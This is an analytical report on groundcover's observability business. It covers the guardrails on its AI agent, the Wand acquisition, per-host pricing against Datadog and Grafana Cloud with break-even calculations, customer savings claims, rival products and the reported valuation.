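- The agent acts with the credentials of a particular user, so it can do only what that person could already do.
- Administrators choose which tools and connections the organisation can use, and can switch one off for everyone.
- Administrators can require approval for particular actions, such as creating or changing a task in Linear, according to Plushcap's *Meet @groundcover*, a summary of a groundcover blog post.
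- Engineers can interrupt the agent and redirect it in the middle of an investigation, a feature that appears in groundcover's *What’s New*.

Agent Mode also suggests configuration changes overnight, and groundcover holds these for human review before anything takes effect.

Permissions establish who is responsible for a change, but they don't ensure that the change is right. An agent with a senior engineer's credentials may have the same right as the engineer to restart every service the company runs. The safest arrangement is for the agent to open a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague can read and test before accepting, though this only works if the colleague does read it.

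Repairing a failure also requires more knowledge than the diagnosis tests measure. Bi and colleagues gave an agent full credit for naming the faulty component, such as quote. But if the quote component is waiting for an outside price list, restarting it would not help. The right repair might be to use a standard delivery price until the list is available again, which is a business decision as much as a technical one.

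### Wand and automatic changes

In September 2026, groundcover bought Wand, an Israeli start-up whose software changes running systems directly. groundcover didn't disclose the price, but CTech reported that it was tens of millions of dollars. Wand's founders and employees are joining groundcover.

Wand deals with a routine problem in Kubernetes. Engineers have to specify how much processor time and memory each service needs, usually before they have seen it under real traffic. Asking for too much wastes resources on every copy of the service, while asking for too little may cause it to slow down or fail when traffic rises. Even a good estimate goes out of date as the software changes.

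Kubernetes has tools that adjust these settings automatically, but they typically work independently and can interfere with one another. Suppose each copy of quote reserves one processor core and uses 40% of it. To save money, one tool cuts the reservation to half a core. Quote's workload hasn't changed, but it now uses 80% of its reservation. A second tool, which adds copies whenever use goes above 70%, starts more of them. A third may then rent another machine to hold the extra copies, which makes the total cost higher than before.

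Riley explains that Wand makes all three decisions together and changes allocations while the services run. Wand says it puts performance and availability first and cuts costs afterwards. In its AWS marketplace listing, *Wand*, the company advertises that customers don't have to define any thresholds.

That convenience is also the main risk. Agent Mode's suggested changes wait for a person, whereas Wand appeals partly because engineers don't have to work through a queue of recommendations. Riley's report doesn't mention an approval step or a limit on how far Wand can reduce a service's memory. A customer would want both, along with a record of every change, before using Wand on checkout. Without that record, an engineer investigating a slow order at 14:05 might not know that Wand had reduced the quote service's memory at 14:04.

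groundcover argues that its stored data will make such mistakes rarer. A service that looks too large on the evidence of the past hour may be the right size for the traffic that arrives every Monday morning, and software with a longer history can take that into account. This is a good reason to keep several weeks of metrics. It isn't much of a reason to keep every trace, since a chart of processor and memory use would show the Monday peak just as well.

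Automation is still more promising for adjusting allocations than for repairing code. The software chooses from a limited range of numbers, can measure the effect within minutes, and can usually reverse a bad choice, though it can't undo the failed orders that choice caused.

groundcover plans to use Wand first on its own backend in customers' accounts, where a smaller footprint would reduce their cloud bills, and also to offer it to customers for their own services. It has given no timeline. The backend is a sensible place to begin, because a mistake there would interrupt the shop's monitoring and leave its sales alone. It is also a demanding one, since the backend's databases need the most memory when engineers and agents are all searching them at once, which is likely to be in the middle of an outage.

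## Does paying per host cost less than paying by data volume?

Paying per host usually costs less for a company whose machines produce a lot of data, and often costs more for one with many machines that each produce little. The two models overlap, because Datadog charges by host as well as by volume, and groundcover's customers pay their own cloud provider for the data they keep.

### What Datadog and Grafana Cloud charge for

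Under volume-based pricing, a customer pays for the amount of telemetry it sends, indexes or stores. In late November 2026, Datadog's *Pricing* listed $0.10 for each gigabyte of logs that Datadog receives, and another $1.70 for each million log lines that it indexes, or makes searchable, for 15 days. If a line averages one kilobyte, a gigabyte contains a million lines, so indexing costs 17 times as much as sending. If lines average 250 bytes, as reliablyobserve's *Cost Model* assumes, indexing a gigabyte costs $6.80. Customers pay 50% more for any volume above their commitment.

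Datadog's Pro plan costs $15 per host per month. Tracing adds $31 to $40 per host, according to *Datadog Pricing Explained* (Churilo, 2026).

Grafana Cloud, Grafana Labs' hosted service, is much cheaper for logs. In mid-November, it charged $0.55 per gigabyte with 30 days' storage ($0.05 to process the logs, $0.40 to write them and $0.10 to retain them). Traces cost the same. Monitoring a Kubernetes host costs $7.20 a month plus about $0.50 for each container (a packaged program running on it), and application monitoring costs $18 per host.

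Metrics can cost more than logs if a developer is careless with labels. The customer label that could split the shop's checkout times into six million series would cost $39,000 a month at Grafana Cloud's starting price of $6.50 per thousand series. Datadog's price differs between groundcover's guides. Churilo gives $1 per hundred extra metrics and *How to reduce log ingestion costs* (2026) gives $5, so the same mistake would cost roughly $60,000 or $300,000.

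AI features have brought new monitoring charges. Grafana Labs charges $1.50 per thousand recorded model responses after the first 30,000 each month, so a support assistant that produced a million responses in a month would cost about $1,455 to monitor. groundcover includes this monitoring in its fee per host.

### What customers throw away

groundcover's Rabinovich described the usual result on a podcast, SE Radio (2026). Engineers want more data, so they add instrumentation. Then the bill arrives and they take some of it out again. Many companies have someone whose main job is to keep the cost of observability under control. Customers also pay their cloud provider to send the data out. Amazon's rate is about $0.09 per gigabyte, or $270 a month for 100 GB a day.

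TRM Labs, which traces money across blockchains, kept a list of approved metrics under its previous vendor. Kubernetes offered hundreds of metrics, but the engineers could keep only a few dozen. Shaffer (2026) writes in *eBPF at Scale*, an article on TRM's own blog, that engineers don't notice such gaps until they need the missing data.

Some of what companies discard is of little use, though. According to groundcover's *SaaS vs Self-Hosted Observability* (2026), Riot Games was sending up to 3.8 petabytes of logs a month, and 40% to 60% of them fed no alert or dashboard. Riot cut 2 petabytes a month. Grafana Labs (2026), which sells tools that find such data automatically, says they have removed 28.5 billion metric series and 26 petabytes of logs, cutting customers' telemetry costs by 30% to 50% on average.

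These tools rate data by its past use. The requests behind the five orders with the wrong delivery price would have looked unused until the customer complained.

Datadog's customers can also archive logs without indexing them. The $0.10 fee includes copying logs to the customer's own storage, and the customer can load them back later for $0.10 per compressed gigabyte scanned, plus the cost of indexing. Churilo objects that customers incur this charge in the middle of an incident and pay for the whole scan, even if the engineer needs only a few lines. That is true, but a company that searches its archive twice a year may still save money by archiving logs.

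Grafana Labs makes much the same complaint as groundcover. Its price list carries the headline "Send more, charge more is broken." Its prices still rise with volume, but the company helps customers discard data they don't use and gives discounts to those who send a lot.

### groundcover's price, and the second bill

In October 2026, groundcover charged $30 per host per month for its Pro plan, $35 for Enterprise and $50 for the on-premises version. The free plan keeps data for only 12 hours. Customers who buy one month at a time through Amazon pay $35 for Pro and $40 for Enterprise, according to AWS Marketplace's *Groundcover. The observability platform for engineers and agents*.

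groundcover bills for the average number of hosts over the month, so a short peak adds little to the licence fee. Suppose the shop runs 200 hosts and adds 400 more for a one-day sale. The average rises to 213, which adds about $470 to an Enterprise bill. On its standard plan, Datadog excludes the busiest 1% of the month, about seven hours, and charges for the highest number of hosts in the remaining hours. The sale lasts longer than seven hours, so the shop would pay for 600 hosts all month.

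Since the size of a host doesn't affect the fee, a company that moved its software from 200 small machines to 50 machines four times as large would cut its groundcover licence from $7,000 a month to $1,750, even though the software would produce the same data. Moving to more, smaller machines would raise the fee, and groundcover acknowledges that a team with many quiet hosts still pays for each one.

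Extra data doesn't raise the licence fee, but it does raise the customer's own bill for computing, storage and network. An independent engineer who tested the product in freshbrewed.science's *Groundcover APM* (2024) observed that most of the computing and data sat in his own cluster, and wondered whether to install Prometheus, Grafana and ClickHouse himself instead.

groundcover states this plainly in its September guide, and says that its cost calculator includes infrastructure. Its marketing is less careful. Churilo compares the $21,000 a month that Datadog charges to receive 7 terabytes of logs a day with the $483 it would cost to keep them in Amazon's storage. The $483 covers storage alone. It leaves out the machines that process and search the logs, as well as groundcover's licence.

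Churilo also describes a team with about 700 Kubernetes hosts that "was paying" Datadog $2.54 million a year and would pay $297,000 with groundcover. Five months later, groundcover called these figures its own modelled comparison, "not an audited third-party benchmark". At the Enterprise price, the licence for 700 hosts is $294,000 a year, which leaves $3,000 for hosting. Amazon storage alone for the team's 5 terabytes of logs a day would cost about $4,100 a year, even if the database compressed them tenfold and deleted them after 30 days. So the comparison either excludes hosting or uses the cheaper Pro plan, which would leave $45,000 for it.

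### A comparison for 200 hosts

Suppose a company has 200 hosts and produces either 20 GB or 500 GB of logs a day, which is 600 GB or 15,000 GB a month. The comparison depends on these assumptions:

- Every host runs all month, and the company pays list prices with annual billing and no discounts or free allowances.
- A log line averages one kilobyte. Datadog indexes every line for 15 days, while the other two keep logs for 30 days.
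- The Datadog customer pays $15 per host, or $46 with tracing.
- The Grafana Cloud customer buys Kubernetes and application monitoring and runs ten containers on each host. That comes to $30.20 per host, plus a platform fee of $19 a month.
- Metrics and traces add nothing to the rivals' bills beyond the fees per host. This favours the rivals.
- The groundcover customer buys the Enterprise plan. Its backend costs $2,000 a month, plus $0.05 for each gigabyte of logs.

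The hosting figures are rough and come from two examples in groundcover's July guide that use other open-source databases. In the first, a system that stores 100 GB of logs a day costs about $380 a month for machines and disk, plus $119 (4 cents per gigabyte) for storage, requests and transfer. In the second, a metrics system for 100 hosts costs about $800. Doubling the $800 and adding the $380 gives roughly $2,000. groundcover's databases may be cheaper to run, but they also have to store traces.

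| | Fees per host, in total | Other fixed costs | Monthly total at 20 GB a day | Monthly total at 500 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| groundcover | $7,000 | $2,000 | $9,030 | $9,750 |
| Grafana Cloud | $6,040 | $19 | $6,389 | $14,309 |
| Datadog without tracing | $3,000 | None | $4,080 | $30,000 |
| Datadog with tracing | $9,200 | None | $10,280 | $36,200 |

At 20 GB a day, groundcover costs more than Grafana Cloud and more than twice as much as Datadog without tracing. At 500 GB it is the cheapest of the four. Its total hardly changes between the two columns, which supports the company's claim that its price is predictable, at least over this range.

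The result for Datadog depends heavily on how much data the customer indexes. A customer that indexed only 15% of its 500 GB a day and archived the rest would pay $8,325 without tracing, less than it would pay for groundcover. Discounts matter less. groundcover's guide cites reports that Datadog's larger customers negotiate 20% to 40% off, but the highest total in the table would still be $21,720 after a 40% discount.

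Grafana Cloud's result depends on the number of containers. With 50 per host, the starting assumption in groundcover's *Calculate and compare your total cost of ownership*, Grafana Cloud's bill would rise by $4,000, and groundcover would be cheaper at both volumes. The table also leaves out the cost of sending logs to the two rivals, which would be up to $1,350 a month at the higher volume if the data crosses the internet uncompressed.

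The website jslet.com, which groundcover cites in its July guide, estimated that Datadog would cost $36,270 a month for 200 hosts, almost the same as the $36,200 here. Its estimate for Grafana Cloud was $8,300, close to the log charges alone in this comparison, so it may have left out the per-host fees. If a company needs only logs, Grafana Cloud may therefore be cheaper even at 500 GB a day.

In the same model, a self-hosted system costs $4,900 a month. Another groundcover guide adds 12 to 22 hours of an engineer's time each month. At the model's rate of $150 an hour, the total is $6,700 to $8,200. For a company with an engineer who can spare the time, that is still less than the estimate for groundcover.

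### The break-even volume

A short formula gives the volume at which groundcover and a rival cost the same. Let H be the number of hosts, p groundcover's monthly fee per host and q the rival's. B is the fixed monthly cost of hosting groundcover's backend, c is what each extra gigabyte costs the customer to host, and r is the rival's price per gigabyte. If the company produces V gigabytes a month, then:

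- groundcover costs Hp + B + cV
- the rival costs Hq + rV.

Setting the two equal and solving for V gives:

**V = (H(p − q) + B) / (r − c)**

The break-even volume is the extra fixed cost of choosing groundcover divided by the saving on each gigabyte. For Datadog without tracing, the extra fixed cost is 200 × $20 + $2,000, or $6,000 a month, and the saving is $1.80 − $0.05, or $1.75 per gigabyte. The break-even volume is therefore 3,429 GB a month, or 114 GB a day.

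| Rival | Fee per host (q) | Price per GB (r) | groundcover is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog without tracing, all logs indexed | $15 | $1.80 | 114 GB a day |
| Datadog without tracing, 15% indexed | $15 | $0.355 | 656 GB a day |
| Grafana Cloud, ignoring the $19 fee | $30.20 | $0.55 | 197 GB a day |
| Datadog with tracing, all logs indexed | $46 | $1.80 | Any volume |

In the last row, Datadog's per-host fees are so high that the top line is negative, so groundcover is cheaper from the first gigabyte. The margin is small, but an extra $300 a month for hosting would raise the break-even point to only about 2 GB a day.

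The number of hosts matters as much as the amount of data. If the company spread the same software over 400 hosts, the break-even against Datadog without tracing would rise from 114 to 190 GB a day. groundcover's calculator defaults to 50 log lines per second on each host. At one kilobyte per line, 200 hosts would produce 864 GB a day, well above every break-even in the table.

The formula works only if r is larger than c. If a rival charged less per gigabyte than the customer would pay to host the data, groundcover would cost less only if its fixed costs were lower, and only at volumes below V. The formula also assumes constant prices, but rivals give volume discounts and charge extra above a commitment, and a backend that runs out of room needs a whole additional machine. Nor does the formula work for a bill made up mostly of metrics, because vendors charge for those by the series.

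A more common problem is that companies don't keep the same amount of data after they switch. Suppose a company sends Datadog 50 GB a day, without tracing, and pays $5,700 a month. By the formula, it should stay. If it moves to groundcover and starts keeping 500 GB a day, it pays $9,750, far less than Datadog would charge for that much. The switch is a good decision if the extra 450 GB a day, and the traces that come with groundcover, are worth $4,050 a month to the company.

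### What customers report

TRM Labs reports the largest saving. Shaffer, one of its engineers, writes that moving to groundcover cut observability costs by more than 80% while TRM collected more than twice as much data. The cost per unit of data therefore fell by more than 90%. Shaffer gives no dollar figures and doesn't say whether the 80% accounts for hosting costs. TRM's previous vendor, which is unnamed, also charged for every query, so companies whose vendors don't charge for queries might save less by switching. Query charges matter more as companies adopt AI agents, which TRM found can query data continuously.

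The move also took work that the percentage may not include. Some of TRM's services ran on Render, a hosting platform where the sensor can't reach the kernel, so the engineers built a separate pipeline for them. They also moved more than 100 dashboards and sent data to both vendors during the changeover. groundcover advertises a typical migration time of 15 minutes.

groundcover republished Shaffer's article on its own site, and its version opens with three more figures, including an 85% reduction in troubleshooting time. None of the three appears in the article on TRM's blog.

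b.well, the healthcare technology company, now pays less than $10,000 a month, down from $15,000 to $30,000, and collects about ten times as much application data. These figures come from groundcover's *b.well Debugs AI-Scale Healthcare Workloads Without Sampling or Surprise Bills*, which doesn't say whether they include hosting. If they don't, a few thousand dollars of hosting would use up much of the saving compared with a $15,000 month. The case study also corrects Azulay, who wrote that b.well had "dropped logs entirely". b.well didn't send logs to Datadog, but it kept them in a separate Grafana system.

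groundcover chose which customers to feature, and a customer whose bill went up is unlikely to appear on its site. Even so, its other figures are lower than TRM's. Churilo (2026), in *Nymbus Cuts Observability Costs by ~67% While Gaining Deeper Production Visibility*, reports that the banking software company Nymbus saves $200,000 a year. The online grocer BigBasket cut its costs by 50%, which is also the average saving against Datadog that groundcover advertises.

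Rivals' customers also report savings after switching. In Grafana Labs' *Alter Domus*, a customer describes moving to Grafana Cloud for half what it had paid before, then cutting its monthly spending by another 46% in early 2026 while more of the company used the service. In any of these cases, some of the saving may come from clean-up during the move or from a discount offered to win the customer.

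There are few independent accounts, and none of those described here compares complete bills from before and after adopting groundcover. Reviewers on Capterra's *groundcover Reviews 2026* praise it as cheaper than Datadog, but one complains of slow queries that sometimes get stuck, and another gave it three stars in October 2024 because inconsistent data made it hard to rely on. On G2's *groundcover Reviews*, an intern found it "resource intensive at times". This is relevant to cost because the customer pays for the resources, but the reviewer gives no measurements.

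Review sites are also poor evidence either way. A November 2024 G2 review on AWS Marketplace calls groundcover, which is observability software, "a game-changer for managing our company landscaping project".

### Are telemetry volumes doubling every few months?

If data volumes are "doubling every few months", as Azulay claims, volume-based pricing would be unsustainable for almost anyone. A company with 500 GB of logs a day that doubled every three months would have 8 terabytes a day after one year and 128 terabytes a day after two.

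The fastest growth in any survey that groundcover cites is much slower. In its September guide, groundcover reports that a 2024 survey by Chronosphere, another observability vendor, found that log data grew by an average of 250% a year. At that rate, volumes grow to three and a half times their size each year and double about every seven months. If Chronosphere meant that volumes rose to 250% of the previous year's, they doubled every nine months. Either would be very fast, but the survey is two years old and comes from a company that benefits from concern about data growth.

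At the other extreme, *Tech Enterprise Cuts Elasticsearch Observability and SIEM Costs by 40%*, an undated case study from the vendor Observo AI, describes growth of more than 30% a year as rapid. At 30%, data volumes take more than two and a half years to double. The case study covers one unnamed company, so it shows only that even this rate of growth can cause an expensive problem.

More recently, in August 2026, Grafana Labs (2026) said that telemetry was growing faster than the insight it produced and that AI was accelerating the problem, but it gave no growth rate. The company's figures for discarded data are totals, so they can't show how quickly volumes are rising.

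groundcover may have a different kind of growth in view. Churilo writes that customers send five to ten times more telemetry than they did with Datadog, and b.well's tenfold increase fits that. But those customers turned off sampling and filters when they switched. A jump like that happens once, and it shows how much data they had been discarding rather than how fast their systems were producing more.

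Paying per host can cost less even with slower growth. If data volume grew 3.5-fold a year, a company with 200 hosts and 50 GB of logs a day would pay less for groundcover than for Datadog without tracing after about eight months. If Azulay's figure were right, groundcover's own price would also become less predictable. After a sixteenfold increase from 500 GB a day, the $0.05 per gigabyte would come to $12,000 a month. With the $2,000 for the backend, hosting would then cost twice as much as the $7,000 licence, unless groundcover can reduce that cost, as it hopes to do with Wand.

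## Which rivals offer something similar?

Several rivals offer most of groundcover's design, and one smaller start-up, Metoro, offers all of it. But in July, Azulay called groundcover "the only platform to harness the potential of eBPF" together with bring-your-own-cloud (BYOC), The Next Web reported. David Klein, co-founder of groundcover's lead investor, One Peak, said the AI era demands a completely different architecture and that groundcover "is the only company that has built it".

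Klein didn't define the architecture, but groundcover's description suggests it has five parts: telemetry stays in the customer's cloud account, eBPF collects it, one product covers logs, metrics and traces, the vendor runs the backend, and AI agents work on the data. Each part is available elsewhere, so the claim depends on the combination of all five.

| Product | As of | Stored in customer's account | eBPF collection | Who runs the backend | AI agent or assistant |
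|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| groundcover | November 2026 | Logs, metrics, traces | Yes | groundcover | Yes |
| Metoro BYOC | 2026 | Logs, metrics, traces | Yes | Metoro | Yes |
| Grafana Cloud BYOC | 2025 | Presumably all three | Through Beyla, a separate free tool | Grafana Labs | Yes |
| Datadog BYOC Logs | August 2026 | Logs; metrics and traces only announced | Yes, but not as part of BYOC | Customer | Yes |
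| Honeycomb Private Cloud | November 2026 | Unclear | Through OpenTelemetry's free tool | Honeycomb | Announced in November |
| New Relic | August 2026 | Nothing | Yes | New Relic | Yes |

### The closest matches

Metoro is the clearest example of a rival with the same architecture as groundcover. Its collector also uses eBPF, and its BYOC version keeps the data in the customer's account while Metoro runs the software. Metoro also sells a version that it hosts itself, whereas Azulay describes BYOC as groundcover's only model.

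Like groundcover, Grafana Labs offers a BYOC product and has built an eBPF tool, Beyla. Customers can send Beyla's data to Grafana's backend, but they have to install and configure two products, while groundcover's customers install one. Grafana Labs also aims BYOC at very large customers, so a company with 200 hosts may not be able to buy it.

The two companies differ more in how they treat data. In its September 2025 announcement, Grafana Labs (2025) promoted a feature that picks out high-value telemetry and "filters out the rest". The company reported more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and over 7,000 customers at the time. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had just led a purchase of shares from existing holders, which brings the company no new money.

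New Relic collects data much as groundcover does but stores it in its own cloud. Its *eBPF agent best practices guide* recommends eBPF for covering many services quickly with "good enough" metrics, and New Relic's older, language-specific collectors for the most critical applications. groundcover similarly recommends OpenTelemetry for services that need complete traces.

New Relic also explains its sampling more clearly than groundcover does. Its metrics count every request, but by default its eBPF collector exports only spans slower than the median for their route, or roughly half of them. The five orders with the wrong delivery price ran at normal speed, so each call to quote would have about an even chance of being exported, and the chance of keeping at least one of the five would be about 97%. A second limit could lower this considerably on a busy machine. Unless the customer raises the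 limit, New Relic keeps only 100 spans per protocol when it can't link them to a parent span, and it doesn't state the period over which it counts them.

The need to instrument code is becoming a weaker barrier, because OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool is free and produces data in a format that all the companies in the table accept. A vendor no longer has to write its own kernel programs to offer monitoring without code changes. Kerner wrote in July that most observability vendors still require developers to instrument their code, and that may be true of how most customers work today.

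Honeycomb describes its Private Cloud product as a "dedicated environment", which could mean a separate installation in either Honeycomb's cloud account or the customer's. The difference matters more to a hospital that can't let outsiders store its data than to a bank that only wants its data kept apart from other customers' data.

### How Datadog's BYOC Logs works

Datadog's nearest answer to groundcover is BYOC Logs, formerly CloudPrem. The old name survives in the software package that customers install. Datadog's *Architecture* describes how a log line travels through it:

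1. The customer's programs send their logs to a worker, a program that runs in the customer's environment. The worker applies whatever processing rules the customer has set up.
2. Indexers turn the logs into searchable files, called splits, and write them to the customer's object storage, such as Amazon's S3.
3. A PostgreSQL database, also in the customer's environment, records where each split is. Other machines merge splits in the background.
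4. An engineer searches in Datadog's web interface. Datadog's backend passes the query to searchers in the customer's environment, which find the right splits and return the matching lines.

If the shop used this to investigate the slow order, the log line recording quote's connection timeout would stay in the shop's own storage until an engineer searched for it, then pass through Datadog's cloud on its way to the screen. groundcover's search results also pass through its vendor's cloud, so neither product is more private on this point.

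Datadog offers a stricter connection option than groundcover. The engine can open the connection to Datadog, so the customer's account doesn't need to accept connections from the internet. Customers can instead use a public address to which Datadog sends its queries. groundcover's control plane connects into the customer's cluster, but only from two addresses.

BYOC Logs may also be easier to maintain than groundcover's databases. It keeps most of its data in object storage, so a customer can add or remove searchers without moving logs between machines. Vanlightly prefers this kind of design to databases such as groundcover's ClickHouse.

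But Datadog's customers have to do more of the maintenance themselves. Datadog supplies the engine as a container image, which the customer installs before deciding how much capacity to give indexing, merging and searching. The engine includes a component called the control plane, but it only schedules indexing jobs and doesn't involve vendor staff managing the account. By the definitions used earlier, BYOC Logs is a self-hosted log store with a vendor-hosted interface.

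The larger omission is metrics and traces. In *Datadog's FQ2 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts (2026)*, chief executive Olivier Pomel told investors in August that BYOC was available for logs and that Datadog had "announced" it for the other two. Until BYOC covers traces, the trace showing that the quote took 3.6 seconds would sit in Datadog's cloud, while the log explaining the delay sat in the shop's own cloud. A company that chose BYOC because its requests contain patients' names would still have a problem, since traces can carry those names too. BYOC Logs is also unavailable on Datadog's two US government sites.

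Some large customers evidently find a logs-only product worth buying. Pomel described a contract with an online media company, worth more than $30 million over several years, that included Datadog's largest BYOC sale so far. The BYOC product replaced another vendor's logging tool at petabyte scale. Datadog has also added Federated Logs, which lets customers search data they keep in outside systems such as Databricks and ClickHouse. Customers can therefore use Datadog's interface without handing over every log or adopting Datadog's engine.

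Datadog also responded to the complaint about cardinality in June, when it introduced Infinite Cardinality Metrics. It says that customers can ask more complex questions of their custom metrics "without incurring any extra costs". If that holds for labels such as the shop's customer label, it would remove one of the most expensive mistakes under Datadog's old pricing. But Pomel's description doesn't make clear what the basic charge is, so it is too early to say that groundcover has lost this advantage.

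### The rivals' AI agents

AI agents don't set groundcover apart either. Observe, another observability company, already had an agent for investigating failures in July 2025, eight months before groundcover launched AI Mode. According to SiliconANGLE's *Observe raises $156M to accelerate enterprise shift to AI-native observability* (2025), it could also generate its own instrumentation. By September 2025, Grafana's assistant was writing queries and building dashboards from plain English. On 3 November 2026, Honeycomb (2026) announced Personal Agents and Team Agents, which pursue goals that engineers set, learn from past investigations and act only within fixed limits.

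Datadog has the widest range of AI agents, which it calls Bits AI. At its June conference, it announced that they could create monitors, identify root causes, and recommend and carry out fixes. Other Bits agents test new releases or write code. The account given by Olivier Pomel, Datadog's chief executive, doesn't make clear which of these features were already on sale. He said a large health insurer was using Bits to investigate incidents and was resolving them faster, but he gave no figures.

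In November, Datadog introduced Scout 1.0, its first AI model built specifically for investigating failures in running software. Scout is still in preview but already powers Bits Investigation. In its results release, reproduced in Earnings Whispers' *Datadog Beat Expectations, Guides In-line* (2026), Datadog promises the performance of the best general models "at a fraction of the inference cost", but it includes no test results. If the claim is right, Datadog can afford to investigate minor alerts that wouldn't justify the cost of a more expensive model. groundcover's customers, by contrast, pay their cloud provider for the model usage in each investigation.

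groundcover does have an advantage in where the AI works, since Agent Mode normally keeps the telemetry with the customer's own cloud provider. Datadog's architecture guide explains how a person searches BYOC logs but not where Bits would process them. A customer that keeps its logs at home for legal reasons would need an answer before turning Bits on.

Outside agents are also using Datadog's data in large numbers. Datadog reported that calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) quadrupled in the second quarter, to more than 22 times their level in the last quarter of 2025. This growth shows that companies aren't waiting for unsampled telemetry before they let agents work on production problems, though it doesn't measure how good the agents' answers are.

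### The company groundcover wants to replace

Datadog's revenue was $1.197 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 35% more than a year earlier. The increase of $311 million was nearly twice the total groundcover has raised. Datadog had about 33,400 customers in June, while groundcover reported at least 250 paying customers in July.

AI companies are an important part of this growth. In August, Datadog counted more than 750 AI customers, including all ten companies it considers the leaders in AI. Of these customers, 31 spent more than $1 million a year and eight spent more than $10 million. Volume-based pricing ought to drive such companies away first, because they produce enormous volumes of telemetry.

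Other customers are spending more too. Growth outside the AI group rose from 18% in the second quarter of 2025 to the high 20s a year later, and Lange (2026), in *Datadog Stock Crashes 14% Despite an Earnings Beat. Is It a Buy?*, reports that it sped up again in the third quarter. Azulay told CTech that customers find Datadog's costs "increasingly difficult to justify". Many customers do complain, but Datadog loses only a few per cent of its existing revenue each year to customers who cancel or cut back, and the average customer spends about 20% more than it did a year before.

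There are signs of pressure on Datadog's prices, though. Its largest customer signed a nine-figure renewal in the summer and reduced its usage around the same time. In the third quarter, several large AI customers renewed early, committing to spend more in return for lower prices. Datadog then forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $1.19 billion to $1.20 billion, roughly the same as in the third. Its shares fell about 14% on 4 November.

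The forecast makes Datadog's business look weaker than it is, because it counts only the minimum that Datadog's largest customer has to pay. That customer spent well above its minimum in the third quarter. Lange calculates that without that customer, the forecast implies growth in the low to mid 30s in percent. After its shares fell, Datadog was still worth about $63 billion, over a hundred times groundcover's reported valuation. Dynatrace, an older rival, was worth $13 billion and Elastic $9 billion, and both were growing at about half Datadog's rate.

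### Two acquisitions above $1 billion

Azulay also told CTech that two companies in the field had been acquired for more than $1 billion each. He didn't name them, but he probably meant Chronosphere and Observe. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, announced in November 2025 that it would buy Chronosphere for $3.35 billion. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, announced in January 2026 that it would buy Observe. Snowflake didn't publish a price, but press reports put it at about $1 billion.

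Neither buyer was mainly an observability company. Palo Alto Networks wanted Chronosphere's telemetry for its own AI agents, which could then look for faults as well as attacks. Snowflake had a more direct interest in Observe, because its venture arm had invested in Observe's $156 million funding round in July 2025 and Observe stored telemetry in a large shared data store built on open formats. Snowflake's customers could keep logs and traces on its platform along with their other data.

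The deals support Azulay's view that the market is changing, but they aren't evidence for groundcover's architecture in particular. Chronosphere's main selling point was helping customers cut how much telemetry they keep. Observe, like groundcover, argued that companies should be able to afford to keep more, and it too reported tripling its revenue in a year. Buyers were willing to pay over a billion dollars for either approach.

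The purchases also leave groundcover with richer competitors. A company that already buys security software from Palo Alto Networks or data storage from Snowflake may get observability as part of a larger contract, at a price a specialist would struggle to match. Dynatrace is also expanding through a deal for Arize, which monitors AI applications. Lange reports that Dynatrace lowered its earnings-per-share forecast because of the deal.

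### Can the large vendors copy the model?

Datadog can afford to compete with groundcover. It spent $492 million on research and development in the third quarter, including $146 million in employee shares. At that rate, it spends as much as groundcover's Series C every 19 days. It also had $5.2 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, so it can buy technology as well as build it. Its BYOC Logs product grew out of Quickwit, a log-search start-up that it bought in January 2025.

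Datadog also has most of the other parts of groundcover's product. It has used eBPF for several years to count requests, errors and delays without code changes, and it has more AI products than groundcover. Extending BYOC to metrics and traces would take engineering work, but Datadog has already announced that it will.

Running the software in customers' accounts would be harder to copy, as Honeycomb's experience suggests. In an October post for Honeycomb (2026), Fred Hebert, who works on Private Cloud, explained that his small team has to package the code of almost every other team in the company and work out how to install it. The other engineers change things faster than his team can review them, so his team built an automatic report on how the private version's settings have drifted from the main product's, and an AI tool to sort the differences.

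groundcover has no separate main product to keep up with. Every engineer there builds for BYOC from the start. Datadog has avoided the problem so far by leaving the operation to its customers. That suits a media company with a team of infrastructure engineers better than it suits a start-up of 20 people.

### Why they may not want to

Price is the stronger reason to expect the large vendors to hold back. In the earlier comparison at 500 GB of logs a day, Datadog without tracing cost $30,000 a month, while groundcover's licence cost $7,000. If Datadog matched that price, it would lose more than three quarters of its revenue from such a customer.

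Moving data into customers' accounts wouldn't save Datadog enough to match groundcover's prices. Azulay told CTech that groundcover can price differently because it doesn't pay for cloud infrastructure. But all the direct costs of providing Datadog's service, including hosting and support, come to about 20% of its revenue. Even if BYOC removed all of them, Datadog could cut its prices by only about 20% before its gross profit per customer fell. groundcover advertises an average saving of 50% against Datadog. Most of that gap must therefore come from groundcover's willingness to earn less per customer, and Datadog's shareholders might not accept lower profits.

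Datadog's shares lost about a seventh of their value in a day after its November forecast combined cheaper renewals for some large customers with a cautious assumption about one other. Investors might react similarly to a general price cut for large customers, because those paying at least $100,000 a year account for about 91% of Datadog's recurring revenue.

However, a vendor can offer BYOC without charging by the host. Datadog can let customers keep their logs in their own cloud and still charge by volume. It can also offer BYOC mainly where it has little existing revenue to lose. The media company's petabytes of logs were in another vendor's tool, so all of Datadog's revenue from them is new. When a very large customer threatens to leave, Datadog can negotiate a lower price for that customer alone.

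With this selective approach, groundcover's best prospects would be companies that produce a lot of data, are too small to get Datadog's deepest discounts, and are willing to pay a separate cloud bill. These companies would care less about Datadog adding metrics and traces to its BYOC product than about the product's price and whether they had to run it themselves.

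## Does the reported valuation fit the company's revenue and growth?

A valuation of about $500 million fits groundcover's growth reasonably well if its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, is $30 million or more. With ARR of $20 million, the valuation makes sense only if the company keeps growing very fast. groundcover hasn't published its ARR, and the valuation comes from press reports.

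### Where the $500 million comes from

On the day of the announcement, CTech put the company's worth at about $500 million and wrote that this was "approximately four times" the figure from the Series B. CTech had interviewed Azulay but gave no source for the figure. Globes attributed the figure to unnamed market sources, and SiliconANGLE repeated CTech's number. According to Ynet's *groundcover raises $100 million as AI strains legacy cloud-monitoring tools*, the company disclosed neither its valuation nor its revenue. CTech and Globes may have spoken to the same people, so their reports may not be independent confirmation of the figure.

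Neither outlet says whether the $500 million valuation includes the new money. If it does, groundcover was worth $400 million before the deal, and investors bought 20% of the company for $100 million. If it doesn't, groundcover was worth $600 million afterwards, and they bought about 17%. Both percentages assume that all the money went into new shares. The calculations below use $500 million. Using $600 million would make every multiple a fifth higher.

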